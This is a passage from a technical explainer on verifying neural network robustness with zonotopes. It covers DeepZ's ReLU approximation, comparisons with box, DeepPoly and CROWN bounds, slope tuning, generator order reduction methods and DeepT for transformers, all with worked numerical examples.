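The lower bound is positive, which proves the property. With boxes, h₁ ∈ [0, 4] and h₂ ∈ [0, 2], so y ∈ [−0.5, 5.5] and the proof fails.

The box's lower bound combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, but no input produces both, because h₁ = 0 requires x₁ = −1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₁ = 1. In the affine forms, ε₁ has a weight of 1 in h₁ and 0.5 in h₂, so its weight in h₁ − h₂ is 0.5.

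The true range is [1.5, 5.5], because the output is 2x₂ + 3.5 if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 3.5 otherwise. The zonotope removes half of the box's overestimate at the lower end. The other half comes from the new symbol, ε₃. The zonotope reaches its minimum of 0.5 at ε₁ = ε₂ = −1 and ε₃ = 1, where z₂ = 0. The true h₂ there is 0, but the parallelogram allows any value up to 1.

### A network where the box has the better lower bound

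With the same inputs, consider a sum of two unstable neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both ReLU inputs have the range [−2, 2], so the formula gives

a = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃

b = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄

a + b = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, with range [−1, 3]

The box gives [0, 4], while the true range is [0, 2] because the sum equals x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). The zonotope's upper bound is tighter than the box's because the ε₂ terms cancel, but its lower bound is looser because each parallelogram extends below zero and the two negative values add up to −1.

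Albarghouthi therefore calls the two approximations of a ReLU incomparable, although the parallelogram has the smaller area. A verifier can run both analyses and intersect the resulting ranges, because every actual value lies in both. In this example the intersection is [0, 3], which is narrower than either range.

### What the error symbols leave out

For these two neurons we can write down exactly what the new symbols stand for. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the forms for a and b are correct when

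ε₃ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1 and ε₄ = |x₁ − x₂| − 1.

The inputs therefore determine both errors, but DeepZ lets ε₃ and ε₄ vary independently of each other and of ε₁ and ε₂.

The two ends of the range [−1, 3] are loose for different reasons. The upper bound is reached only when ε₃ = ε₄ = 1. But |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| equals 2 max(|x₁|, |x₂|), which is at most 2, so ε₃ + ε₄ is never positive. The pairs (ε₃, ε₄) that can occur fill only half of the square that DeepZ allows. Adding the constraint ε₃ + ε₄ ≤ 0 would lower the upper bound to 2, which is exact.

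That inequality would not improve the lower bound, which requires ε₁ = ε₃ = ε₄ = −1. The errors ε₃ and ε₄ can both be −1, but only when x₁ = x₂ = 0. However, ε₁ = −1 means x₁ = −1. The lower bound is loose because the zonotope omits this relation between the errors and the input.

The affine forms before the ReLU contain enough information to derive both relations, since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ share noise symbols. DeepZ loses the relations because its formula uses only the range of each neuron. The loss compounds in a deeper network because wider ranges make more neurons unstable and give each of them a larger error.

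### Why to subtract class scores before taking the range

Later neurons share the error symbols that DeepZ introduces, just as they share the input symbols. If two class scores both depend on an unstable neuron, its error symbol appears in both and can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

The running example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this matters. It extends the previous network with a second hidden layer, p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b), and two class scores, p + q + 1 and q. The first class always scores between 1 and 3 higher than the second.

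DeepZ's affine forms for the second layer are

p = 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375ε₃ + 0.375ε₄ + 0.375ε₅

q = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.25ε₃ − 0.25ε₄ + 0.5ε₆

The first score then has the range [−0.25, 5.5] and the second [−1, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−2.25, 6.5], which includes both negative and positive values and so doesn't prove which class wins. Subtracting the affine forms before computing the range cancels q, including its error symbol ε₆, and leaves p + 1, whose range is [0.25, 4]. The lower bound is positive, so the first class wins on every input.

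Waiting until the end to compute a range matters just as much for other kinds of bounds. Singh and colleagues report that in their verifier, DeepPoly, subtracting the ranges of the two scores gives [−1, 5.5], while treating the difference as one more neuron gives the tighter range [1, 4].

### Using a known box in the ReLU step

The example also shows how a dip in one layer affects the next. The sum a + b is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. But DeepZ computes the range as [−1, 3], so it treats the neuron as unstable and adds the symbol ε₅ for an error that doesn't exist.

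Jordan and colleagues avoid this by using a box that another method has already computed. For each neuron, they intersect the box's range with the zonotope's and use the resulting l and u in DeepZ's formula. The step is sound because the output contains the ReLU of every point in both the box and the zonotope. In the example, the box gives [0, 4] for a + b and the intersection is [0, 3], so the neuron is stable and p = a + b, with no new symbol.

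Suppose a residual connection then subtracts x₁. The true range of p − x₁ is [0, 1]. DeepZ gives [−0.25, 2.5], while using the known box gives the affine form 1 + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, whose range is [0, 2].

Jordan and colleagues state that their zonotope always lies strictly inside DeepZ's. The score difference p + 1 is a counterexample. With the known box, its affine form is 2 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which has the range [0, 4]. The lower bound therefore falls from 0.25 to 0, which is too low to prove that the first class wins. They assume in their proof that a tighter range reduces both the slope λ and the error μ. This is true when the box lowers u, but raising l, as the box does here, reduces μ and increases λ = u/(u − l), so the form extends further over points that the box has already excluded.

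The remedy is to keep the box alongside the new zonotope. We know that p lies in [0, 3], so p + 1 is at least 1.

The benefit depends on how the box is computed. Jordan and colleagues found that boxes from ordinary interval arithmetic improved DeepZ's zonotopes only slightly, while tighter boxes from an optimisation method called BDD+ helped more. On a fully connected MNIST network, the tighter boxes raised the lower bound after the verifier's first stage from −16.5 to −13.0. After the last stage the difference was smaller, −5.6 against −4.5, but the whole run took 107 seconds instead of 169.

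### The smallest parallelogram is not always the best one

DeepZ's slope λ = u/(u − l) minimises the area of the parallelogram for one neuron, but any slope between 0 and 1 is sound. For a general slope, the affine form is

y = λx + μ + με_new, where μ is half the larger of (1 − λ)u and −λl.

A slope of 0 gives y the range [0, u] and drops all the shared symbols, as a box does. A slope of 1 keeps the neuron's whole dependence on its input and adds an error of −l/2 on either side.

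For the neuron with input x = ε₁ and output y = ReLU(x), DeepZ's slope of 0.5 gave x − y the range [−1, 0.5] instead of the true [−1, 0]. With a slope of 1, y = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, so x − y = −0.5 − 0.5ε₂ and the range is exactly [−1, 0]. The parallelogram with slope 1 gives this exact range despite having twice the area of DeepZ's, because the extra area adds no values of x − y outside the true range.

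The best slope also depends on whether the verifier needs a lower or an upper bound on the output. For the sum a + b, using the same slope λ for both neurons gives a range from −2λ to 2λ + 4 max(λ, 1 − λ). At λ = 0, the lower bound is 0, which is exact, and the upper bound is 4. At λ = 0.5, the upper bound reaches its minimum of 3, but the lower bound drops to −1. A verifier can therefore prove that the sum never falls below −0.5 by using a slope of 0, and that it never exceeds 3.5 by using a slope of 0.5.

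A verifier can therefore treat the slopes as parameters and tune them for the property being verified. It computes the lower bound on the score difference and the gradient of that bound with respect to every slope, then changes the slopes slightly to raise the bound, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. Every set of slopes in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and keep the best bound found so far.

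*Certifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, a student project at ETH Zurich, uses gradient steps to adjust the slopes in DeepZ. After each step, it resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. It computes the loss from differences between the affine forms of class scores, so the optimization tightens the bounds on these differences, which determine robustness.

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, measured the effect of tuning. They tested a monDEQ, a network that applies a single layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. The layer had 87 neurons, and they checked local robustness at radius 0.05 for 100 MNIST images. Attacks failed on 75 of the images, so at most 75 could be robust.

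| Slope tuning | Images certified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 7.8 s |
| 60 gradient steps | 27 | 13.9 s |
| 200 gradient steps | 30 | 17.5 s |

Tuning raised the number of certified images by a quarter but more than doubled the average time. Müller and colleagues limited the extra time by tuning only when an image was close to being certified. Still, 45 images on which the attacks failed were not certified.

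Work on slopes in 2026 has concentrated on activation functions other than the ReLU. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, start from the observation that any slope m can be made sound by shifting the line. For an activation function f on the range [l, u], the line mx + b lies above the graph if

b = the largest value of f(x) − mx for x between l and u.

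The smallest value gives a line below the graph. Some functions, such as the sigmoid, have a formula for the points where this maximum can occur. For others, such as GELU, which many language models use, Kern and colleagues first enclose the function between two graphs made of straight pieces. They do this once, before the gradient search, so trying a new slope takes little computation.

The SLiR verifier proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. It uses separate upper and lower lines instead of zonotopes, but shifting the lines works for zonotopes too. If both lines have the same slope m, the centre of the new term is the average of the two shifts, and the new symbol's weight is half their difference. For the ReLU, this gives the general form above.

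### Parallel lines and separate lines

Fast-Lin, the verifier of Weng and colleagues, gives the same bounds as DeepZ even though it works backward and has no noise symbols. The first example shows why. To bound y = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5 from below, Fast-Lin needs an upper bound on h₂, because h₂ has a negative weight. It uses the upper edge of the parallelogram, 0.5z₂ + 1, and gets

y ≥ z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1) + 1.5 = 2.5 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂.

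DeepZ gives y = 3 + 0.5ε₁ + 1.5ε₂ − 0.5ε₃. The minimum occurs at ε₃ = 1, where y reduces to 2.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 1.5ε₂, the same expression. Both have a minimum of 0.5.

Let w be the weight of an unstable neuron in the quantity to be bounded from below. Fast-Lin uses the lower edge, λx, if w is positive and the upper edge, λx + 2μ, if w is negative. In DeepZ, the neuron contributes wλx + wμ + wμε. The lowest value of the last two terms is 0 for positive w and 2wμ for negative w, which matches Fast-Lin. Since both edges have slope λ, the weights passed to the previous layer are the same whichever edge is used. The two methods therefore compute the same ranges in one layer, which give the same slopes there and the same ranges in the next.

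This argument fails if the upper and lower lines have different slopes. DeepPoly and CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, keep the upper edge of DeepZ's parallelogram but use a lower line y = αx whose slope α can differ from λ. Any α between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly uses α = 0 if u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports that DeepPoly and CROWN give numerically identical bounds, as do DeepZ and Fast-Lin.

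DeepPoly's shape is a triangle, not a zonotope. With α = 0, its corners are (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u). DeepPoly stores one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron instead of an affine form, and works backward through these bounds to find a range. The triangle's area is half of (u − l) times the smaller of u and −l, which never exceeds the parallelogram's area of −ul. The areas are equal when u = −l. For the range from −0.2 to 1.8, the triangle's area is 0.2 and the parallelogram's is 0.36.

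A smaller area again does not guarantee a better bound:

| Quantity, for inputs in [−1, 1] | Box | DeepZ and Fast-Lin | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 | [−0.5, 5.5] | [0.5, 5.5] | [0.5, 5.5] | [1.5, 5.5] |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x₁) − 0.5x₁ | [−0.5, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |

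In the second row, a single DeepPoly analysis gives the same bounds as the zonotope and the box together. In the third row, DeepZ is exact but DeepPoly is not, because the lower edge of DeepZ's parallelogram is 0.5x₁, which cancels the second term, while DeepPoly's lower line is 0, which leaves −0.5x₁.

Separate lines also make slopes easier to tune. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates how the lower line can rotate anywhere between slopes 0 and 1 while the upper line stays in place. In a zonotope, the two edges share a slope, so moving λ away from u/(u − l) to improve the lower edge loosens the upper edge. This is why the sum a + b needed a different slope for each bound.

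On real networks, bounds with separate lower and upper lines are usually tighter. Müller and colleagues describe them as typically more precise than zonotopes, with the same growth in running time. They still used a zonotope because their method has to check whether the set of activations after one step lies inside the previous step's set. A zonotope describes these sets directly, whereas DeepPoly's bounds describe activations in terms of the network's inputs, and eliminating the inputs to get a set of activations is computationally hard.

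### Treating several neurons together

Choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit, because DeepZ, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN all approximate one ReLU at a time, and the tightest convex shape for one ReLU is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tested how much verification improves when the triangle is used for every neuron and the resulting linear programs are solved exactly, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time.

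The exact solutions certified radii only slightly larger than those from Wong and Kolter's method, which gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin and DeepZ for ReLU networks. The smallest perturbations that attacks found were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. This fits the gains that Müller and colleagues saw from tuning. A small improvement in the bound is enough to verify an image whose lower bound is just below zero, but not the others.

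The first example has the same limit. Its lower bound of 0.5 depends only on the upper edge of the parallelogram, which is also an edge of the triangle, so using the triangle doesn't raise the bound to the true value of 1.5. For the sum a + b, the triangle gives [0, 3]. Lowering the upper bound to 2 requires an inequality involving both neurons, a + b ≤ x₁ + 1.

Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities of this type. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), they can verify useful levels of robustness for CIFAR-10 networks with around 100,000 neurons, but too much error accumulates in networks with more than ten layers.

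Jordan and colleagues use zonotopes to recover some of the lost relations. Their verifier, ZonoDual, computes a zonotope for every layer, then uses a Lagrangian method to replace the equations linking the layers with adjustable penalties. This splits the problem into one small problem per hidden layer, which is to find the lowest value of a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs and their ReLU outputs over all points of that layer's zonotope. Any setting of the penalties gives a valid lower bound for the network, and gradient steps improve the bound.

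Each small problem is still NP-hard, so ZonoDual splits the layer's neurons into pairs and handles both ReLUs in each pair exactly. A pair's zonotope is a polygon, which has 2m corners if its m generators are in general position. The lowest value occurs at a corner, at a point where the polygon meets a coordinate axis, or at the origin, so the verifier only has to compare these points. In the last layers, it can merge pairs into groups of up to 20 neurons and give each group to an exact solver.

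Jordan and colleagues compared ZonoDual with four other verifiers on MNIST networks. CROWN and BDD+ treat each neuron separately, PRIMA uses multi-neuron relaxations, and β-CROWN splits unstable neurons into their two cases and bounds each separately.

| Network | Radius | CROWN | BDD+ | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 neurons | 0.026 | 16.0% (1 s) | 19.8% (7 s) | 28.5% (24 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) |
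| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 15.8% (3 s) | 16.6% (6 s) | 52.6% (38 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) |

Treating neurons in pairs certified more images than treating them one by one, especially on the convolutional network. But β-CROWN certified more images than ZonoDual on both networks and was faster on the convolutional one, so these results are not evidence that zonotopes work better than splitting.

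*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) handles a whole layer at once by bounding a weighted sum of all its ReLU outputs. It requires the vector z of ReLU inputs to lie in a known box and a known ellipsoid, and to equal Wx + b for some x in another ellipsoid, which describes the layer's inputs. The last condition retains the information that DeepZ's formula discards. In the second example, it rules out the case where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both 2. The method then relaxes the problem to a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices.

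No efficient method can recover all of these relations in general, unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that approximating the largest output of a ReLU network to within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with only two layers.

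## How fast does the number of generators grow, and how is it reduced?

The zonotope at any layer has one generator for each uncertain input and one for each unstable ReLU in the layers before it. An affine layer changes the generator matrix G but removes no columns, so G gets wider as the analysis moves through the network. The width of G largely determines how much time and memory a verifier needs. When G gets too wide, the verifier can replace the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. This step is called order reduction and comes from control theory.

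### What each generator costs

In an affine layer with n inputs and m outputs, running the network on a single input takes mn multiplications. Computing WG takes mnq, where q is the number of columns of G, because the verifier multiplies every column by W. The new matrix has mq entries. The ReLU step and the range formula need only about one operation per entry, so the matrix product takes most of the time.

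ConvSuper, the largest network in the DeepZ experiments, has 784 inputs and 88,500 neurons. If a tenth of the neurons are unstable, G ends up with 784 + 8,850 = 9,634 columns. A fully connected layer from 10,000 neurons to another 10,000 then takes 10⁸ multiplications for one input and almost 10¹² for the zonotope. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, G holds 96 million weights, which take up about 385 MB in single precision. If every neuron were unstable, G would need 3.6 GB. Singh and colleagues also store each weight as an interval to guard against rounding errors, which doubles the memory.

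If each layer adds the same number of unstable neurons, q grows in proportion to depth, and the total time grows with the square of the depth. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) gives the time for κ layers of at most n neurons as on the order of n²qκ for a zonotope and n³κ² for CROWN and DeepPoly. If every neuron is unstable, q is roughly nκ and the two expressions agree. If few neurons are unstable, the zonotope takes less time, because q is smaller and the expression for CROWN and DeepPoly does not depend on q.

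The DeepZ experiments showed that wider input regions take longer to analyse because they make more neurons unstable. If a first-layer neuron has the value c before its ReLU at the centre of an L-infinity ball of radius r, its range over the ball is c ± rs, where s is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron becomes unstable once r exceeds |c|/s. For c = 1.2 and s = 15, this threshold is 0.08.

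Results for sigmoid and tanh networks support this explanation. The sigmoid and tanh curves have no straight pieces, so DeepZ adds a noise symbol for every neuron whose value can vary, however small the region. Singh and colleagues found that the running time for these networks hardly changed with the radius.

A verifier can avoid some symbols by rewriting the network. PyRAT, the verifier of Lemesle and colleagues, turns max pooling into ReLUs. An earlier tool had used

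max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b),

which adds up to three noise symbols. The last two terms always add up to b, so PyRAT uses max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and adds at most one. This also tightens the bounds. If b lies in [−1, 1], DeepZ's formula turns ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) into b plus an error of up to 0.5 in either direction, although the exact answer is b.

### Girard's method

The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension, which here is the number of neurons in the layer. Antoine Girard published the best-known reduction method in 2005, for predicting the states of physical systems. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, describe it in a form that reduces a zonotope with n neurons to order ρ as follows:

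1. Give each generator a score: the sum of its absolute entries minus the largest of them.
2. Keep the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores.
3. For each neuron i, add up the absolute weights that the remaining generators have for it, and call the total δᵢ.
4. Replace the remaining generators with n new ones. The i-th has the entry δᵢ for neuron i and zeros elsewhere.

The reduced zonotope has ρn generators and the same centre. It contains the original zonotope because the discarded generators could move neuron i by at most δᵢ, and the new ones can move each neuron i independently by any amount up to δᵢ.

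The score measures how much precision would be lost by merging a generator into the box. A generator with a single nonzero entry scores zero because it is parallel to an axis and only makes one side of the box longer. A generator that moves many neurons by similar amounts scores high because the box would let those neurons vary independently.

Suppose that the generators (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3) go into the box. Then δ₁ = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and δ₂ = 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the new generators are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). The range of each neuron stays the same. But the old generators contributed |0.2 − 0.1| + |−0.1 − 0.3| = 0.5 to the half-width of x₁ − x₂, and the new ones contribute 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. (This example still has two generators at the end. Boxing saves generators only when more than n of them go into the box.)

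The network with the class scores p + q + 1 and q shows how such a loss can ruin a proof. Its six noise symbols have these generators:

| Symbol | Weight in first score | Weight in second score | Girard's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| ε₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε₃ | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ε₄ | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| ε₅ | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| ε₆ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without reduction, the first score minus the second is at least 0.25, which proves that the first class wins. Reducing the zonotope to five generators puts ε₁, ε₄ and ε₅ into the box and leaves the bound at 0.25. Reducing it to four also puts ε₃ into the box, which lowers the bound to −0.25, so the proof fails.

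Christophe Combastel's variant of the method ranks generators by their Euclidean length instead. With four generators, it keeps ε₁, which is long but could be boxed without loss. It boxes either ε₂ or ε₆, which would have cancelled in the subtraction, so the bound falls to −1.25.

The best time to reduce a zonotope also depends on what the network computes next. One layer earlier, the two neurons are p and q, and the score difference is p + 1. Replacing the zonotope with a box there leaves the range of p unchanged, so the reduction does not weaken this proof.

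### Rotated boxes, clusters and absorption

A box with sides parallel to the axes fits badly when the discarded generators point in other directions. For the generators (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.1), this box has half-widths of 0.4 and an area of 0.64. The two generators are perpendicular, so a box rotated by 45 degrees encloses the set they generate exactly, with an area of 0.24.

Kopetzki and colleagues choose the rotation by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Their method rotates the generators so that these directions line up with the coordinate axes, replaces them with an enclosing box and rotates the box back. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies PCA only to the discarded generators and proves that this minimises an upper bound on the volume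 of the box. A rotated box can widen the range of a single neuron, which is a drawback for neural networks because DeepZ's ReLU step depends on these ranges.

Other methods drop the requirement that the sides be perpendicular. Line clustering sorts the generators into n groups with similar directions and uses one representative direction per group. An exhaustive search tries combinations of n existing generators as the sides of the new shape. Direct optimisation chooses the entries of the new matrix to minimise the new zonotope's volume while ensuring that it contains the old one.

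Kopetzki and colleagues tested these methods on random zonotopes and reduced each to order 1, so that n generators remained. They measured looseness as the n-th root of the new volume divided by the old, where 1 would mean no loss:

| Method | 3 dimensions, order 6 | 6 dimensions, order 6 | Mean time in 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.33 | 1.67 | under 0.0005 s |
| PCA | 1.28 | 1.59 | 0.001 s |
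| Line clustering | 1.32 | 2.47 | 0.18 s |
| Direct optimisation | 1.20 | 1.39 | 3.4 s |
| Exhaustive search | 1.18 | 1.45 | 556 s |

Line clustering did well on most three-dimensional zonotopes but sometimes failed badly. In six dimensions its worst result was 21.8. From about 20 dimensions upward, only the box and PCA methods finished in a reasonable time. In 60 dimensions, PCA was 7.6% tighter per dimension than the box for zonotopes of order 10, and 2.4% tighter for order 30.

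These results are of little help in choosing a method for a neural network, because even a small network has layers with hundreds of neurons, and its generators do not point in random directions. The shapes being reduced can also matter more than the method. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compared several methods on a pendulum that swings against a wall, and concluded that the volume errors depended mainly on the geometry of the sets. In that comparison, Girard's method added 0.67% to the volume on average and 2% at most.

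Joseph Scott and colleagues devised a method that covers the surplus by lengthening existing generators instead of creating a box. For this it picks n generators that form a basis, meaning that every other generator is a weighted sum of them. With the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), the surplus generator (0.2, 0) equals 0.1 times the first plus 0.1 times the second, so the method lengthens the basis generators to (1.1, 1.1) and (1.1, −1.1). The first neuron's half-width stays at 2.2, while the second's grows from 2 to 2.2.

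*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) combines boxing and absorption. It starts from the wrapping effect, the growth of the enclosure caused by repeated boxing. For example, if a square rotates by 45 degrees in each step, its true size never changes, but a box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. After ten rounds of rotating and boxing, the enclosure is 32 times too wide.

Their method, RAZeR, predicts this loss one step ahead. If M is the next matrix to be applied, boxing a generator g increases the total half-width after that step by

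‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖ Mg ‖₁,

where |M| and |g| contain absolute values and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute entries of a vector. For the subtraction x₁ − x₂, M is the row (1, −1). The generator (0.2, 0.1) then costs 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and (−0.1, 0.3) costs 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The increase from 0.5 to 0.7 in the earlier example therefore came entirely from the first generator. A similar formula gives the cost of absorbing a generator, and RAZeR absorbs those for which absorption costs less than boxing.

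Krsmanović and colleagues tested RAZeR on eleven scenarios with nonlinear physical systems. In almost all of them, its final sets were tighter than those of the best of four other methods (Girard's, Combastel's, Scott's and PCA). It took 10% longer on average. They attribute its worse results on two groups of benchmarks to poor predictions of the next matrix. A feedforward network would avoid this problem because the next layer's weights are known exactly. Krsmanović and colleagues mention network verification as a possible use but report no tests on networks.

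### How network verifiers limit their generators

Neural network verifiers mostly use simple rules to reduce the number of generators. Albarghouthi says the usual practice is to occasionally project out some of them using a heuristic. Deleting a generator without covering the values it allowed is unsafe, because the smaller zonotope might miss real activations. PyRAT lets the user set a maximum number of noise symbols and merges symbols to stay below it. It offers several criteria for choosing which symbols to merge, including one by Masahide Kashiwagi. Lemesle and colleagues note that merging keeps the analysis correct but makes it less precise, and that the best settings depend on the network.

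Girard's method is of little use in the widest layers. In the example with 10,000 neurons and 9,634 columns, the order is already below 1, and the method's box could add as many as 10,000 columns. ConvSuper ends with two layers of 512 neurons, where the same 9,634 columns would make the order almost 19. Reducing the order to 2 would leave 1,024 columns and make the next matrix product about nine times faster, but it would save little memory, because the full matrix for 512 neurons takes only 20 MB. Müller and colleagues keep the new errors in a separate box until the next affine layer.

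A verifier can also process wide matrices faster on a graphics processor (GPU). PyRAT does this for large networks, but it then loses its protection against rounding errors because it cannot control the rounding direction on the GPU.

### DeepT and multi-norm zonotopes

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, create noise symbols much faster than ReLU networks do. A transformer represents each word as a vector of numbers, its embedding. Its attention layers compute a score for every pair of words by multiplying activations with each other. A ReLU network multiplies activations only by fixed weights, which a zonotope handles exactly. The product of two affine forms is

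(c + Σaᵢεᵢ)(d + Σbᵢεᵢ) = cd + Σ(cbᵢ + daᵢ)εᵢ + (Σaᵢεᵢ)(Σbᵢεᵢ).

The last term is not affine, so the simplest sound rule replaces it with a new noise symbol whose weight is (Σ|aᵢ|)(Σ|bᵢ|). For (1 + ε₁)(1 − ε₁), the linear terms cancel and the rule gives 1 + ε₂, which has the range [0, 2]. The true product is 1 − ε₁², which lies in [0, 1].

Stable ReLUs add no new symbols, but a product of two uncertain activations generally does, because it cannot be represented exactly. A sentence of 20 words has 400 pairs of words, each with an attention score that needs at least one new symbol. The softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, needs further approximations.

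*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepT, a zonotope verifier for these networks. It covers replacing words in a sentence with synonyms and moving a word's embedding by a limited distance, which may be measured in the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the l2 norm (Euclidean distance).

Such a region is not a box. An ordinary zonotope can enclose an l2 ball only loosely, because its noise symbols vary independently and can all reach their limits at once. DeepT therefore uses a multi-norm zonotope, which has two kinds of symbols:

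x = c + α₁φ₁ + … + αₖφₖ + β₁ε₁ + … + βₘεₘ.

Each ε may still take any value in [−1, 1], while the vector (φ₁, …, φₖ) must have an l1 or l2 norm of at most 1. An l2 ball of radius r around an embedding c is then exactly the set of points whose i-th entry is cᵢ + rφᵢ. Affine layers remain exact because they only change the centre and the weights.

To find a range, the verifier needs the largest value of α₁φ₁ + … + αₖφₖ under the shared limit. For 3φ₁ + 4φ₂, the maximum would be 3 + 4 = 7 if the symbols were independent. Under the l2 limit, the maximum is 5, reached when (φ₁, φ₂) points in the same direction as (3, 4), at φ₁ = 0.6 and φ₂ = 0.8. Under the l1 limit, the maximum is 4, reached when only the symbol with the larger weight is nonzero, at φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1.

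Mathematicians call the norm that gives this maximum the dual norm. The dual of the l2 norm is the l2 norm itself, and the dual of the l1 norm is the largest absolute entry. The range of a neuron is therefore

c ± (‖α‖_dual + |β₁| + … + |βₘ|).

With independent symbols, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, which is the ordinary formula. The shared limit matters more as the number of symbols grows. For 128 symbols with a weight of 1 each, the half-width is 128 if the symbols are independent and √128, or about 11.3, under the l2 limit.

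Order reduction still works in this domain, and a verifier can apply it to the ε symbols alone. The products and the softmax keep adding ε symbols, while the number of φ symbols stays fixed at the number of uncertain embedding entries. Boxing the φ symbols would be sound but would discard their shared limit.

DeepT certified average radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. Bonaert and colleagues also report the first certificates for long sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. Checking all combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. The experiments needed a lot of GPU memory for 2021. According to the DeepT code repository, running them with the faster variant, DeepT-Fast, requires a GPU with 11 GB, and reproducing all of them requires 24 GB.

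Researchers have not settled on zonotopes for transformers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the whole area as still "at a very early stage". They bound each product of two activations with planes instead of noise symbols. Two planes lie above the product, and the lower one is the tighter bound at each point. The minimum of the two planes can be written with a ReLU, so known ReLU approximations apply. On most of 1,400 tasks with sentiment classifiers, their bounds were tighter than those of an earlier method that uses one fixed plane. They did not compare against DeepT, so the results do not show which approach is better.

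### Repeated propagation

Reduction matters most when a program applies a network repeatedly, for example to predict a machine's state step by step. The output zonotope of each step becomes the input of the next, so the number of generators would keep growing if nothing limited it. Fingerhut and colleagues tested zonotopes in this setting as part of a study of networks that don't need them.

Their networks compute f(x) = g(x) − h(x), where g and h are monotone: no output falls when an input rises. They ensure this by using only weights that are zero or positive, together with increasing activation functions. If every input lies between a lower corner a and an upper corner b, then g lies between g(a) and g(b), and likewise for h. So

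g(a) − h(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(b) − h(a),

and a verifier only has to run the network at two points.

The bounds depend on how one splits f. For example, f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| has the true range [0, 1] on [0, 2]. Splitting it as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives the bounds [−2, 2], while min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore add the size of the bounds to the training loss, so that training favours splits with tighter bounds.

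They first compared verification methods on networks that approximate a wavy function of one variable. The table shows the size of each method's enclosure divided by the size of the range found by sampling:

| Layers | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN (CROWN with tuned slopes) | Two-point bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

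Zonotopes became looser as the networks got deeper, and their running time rose from 6.5 times that of the two-point bounds on two-layer networks to 32 times on eight-layer networks. α-CROWN stayed almost exact but took 20,600 times as long as the two-point bounds on the eight-layer networks.

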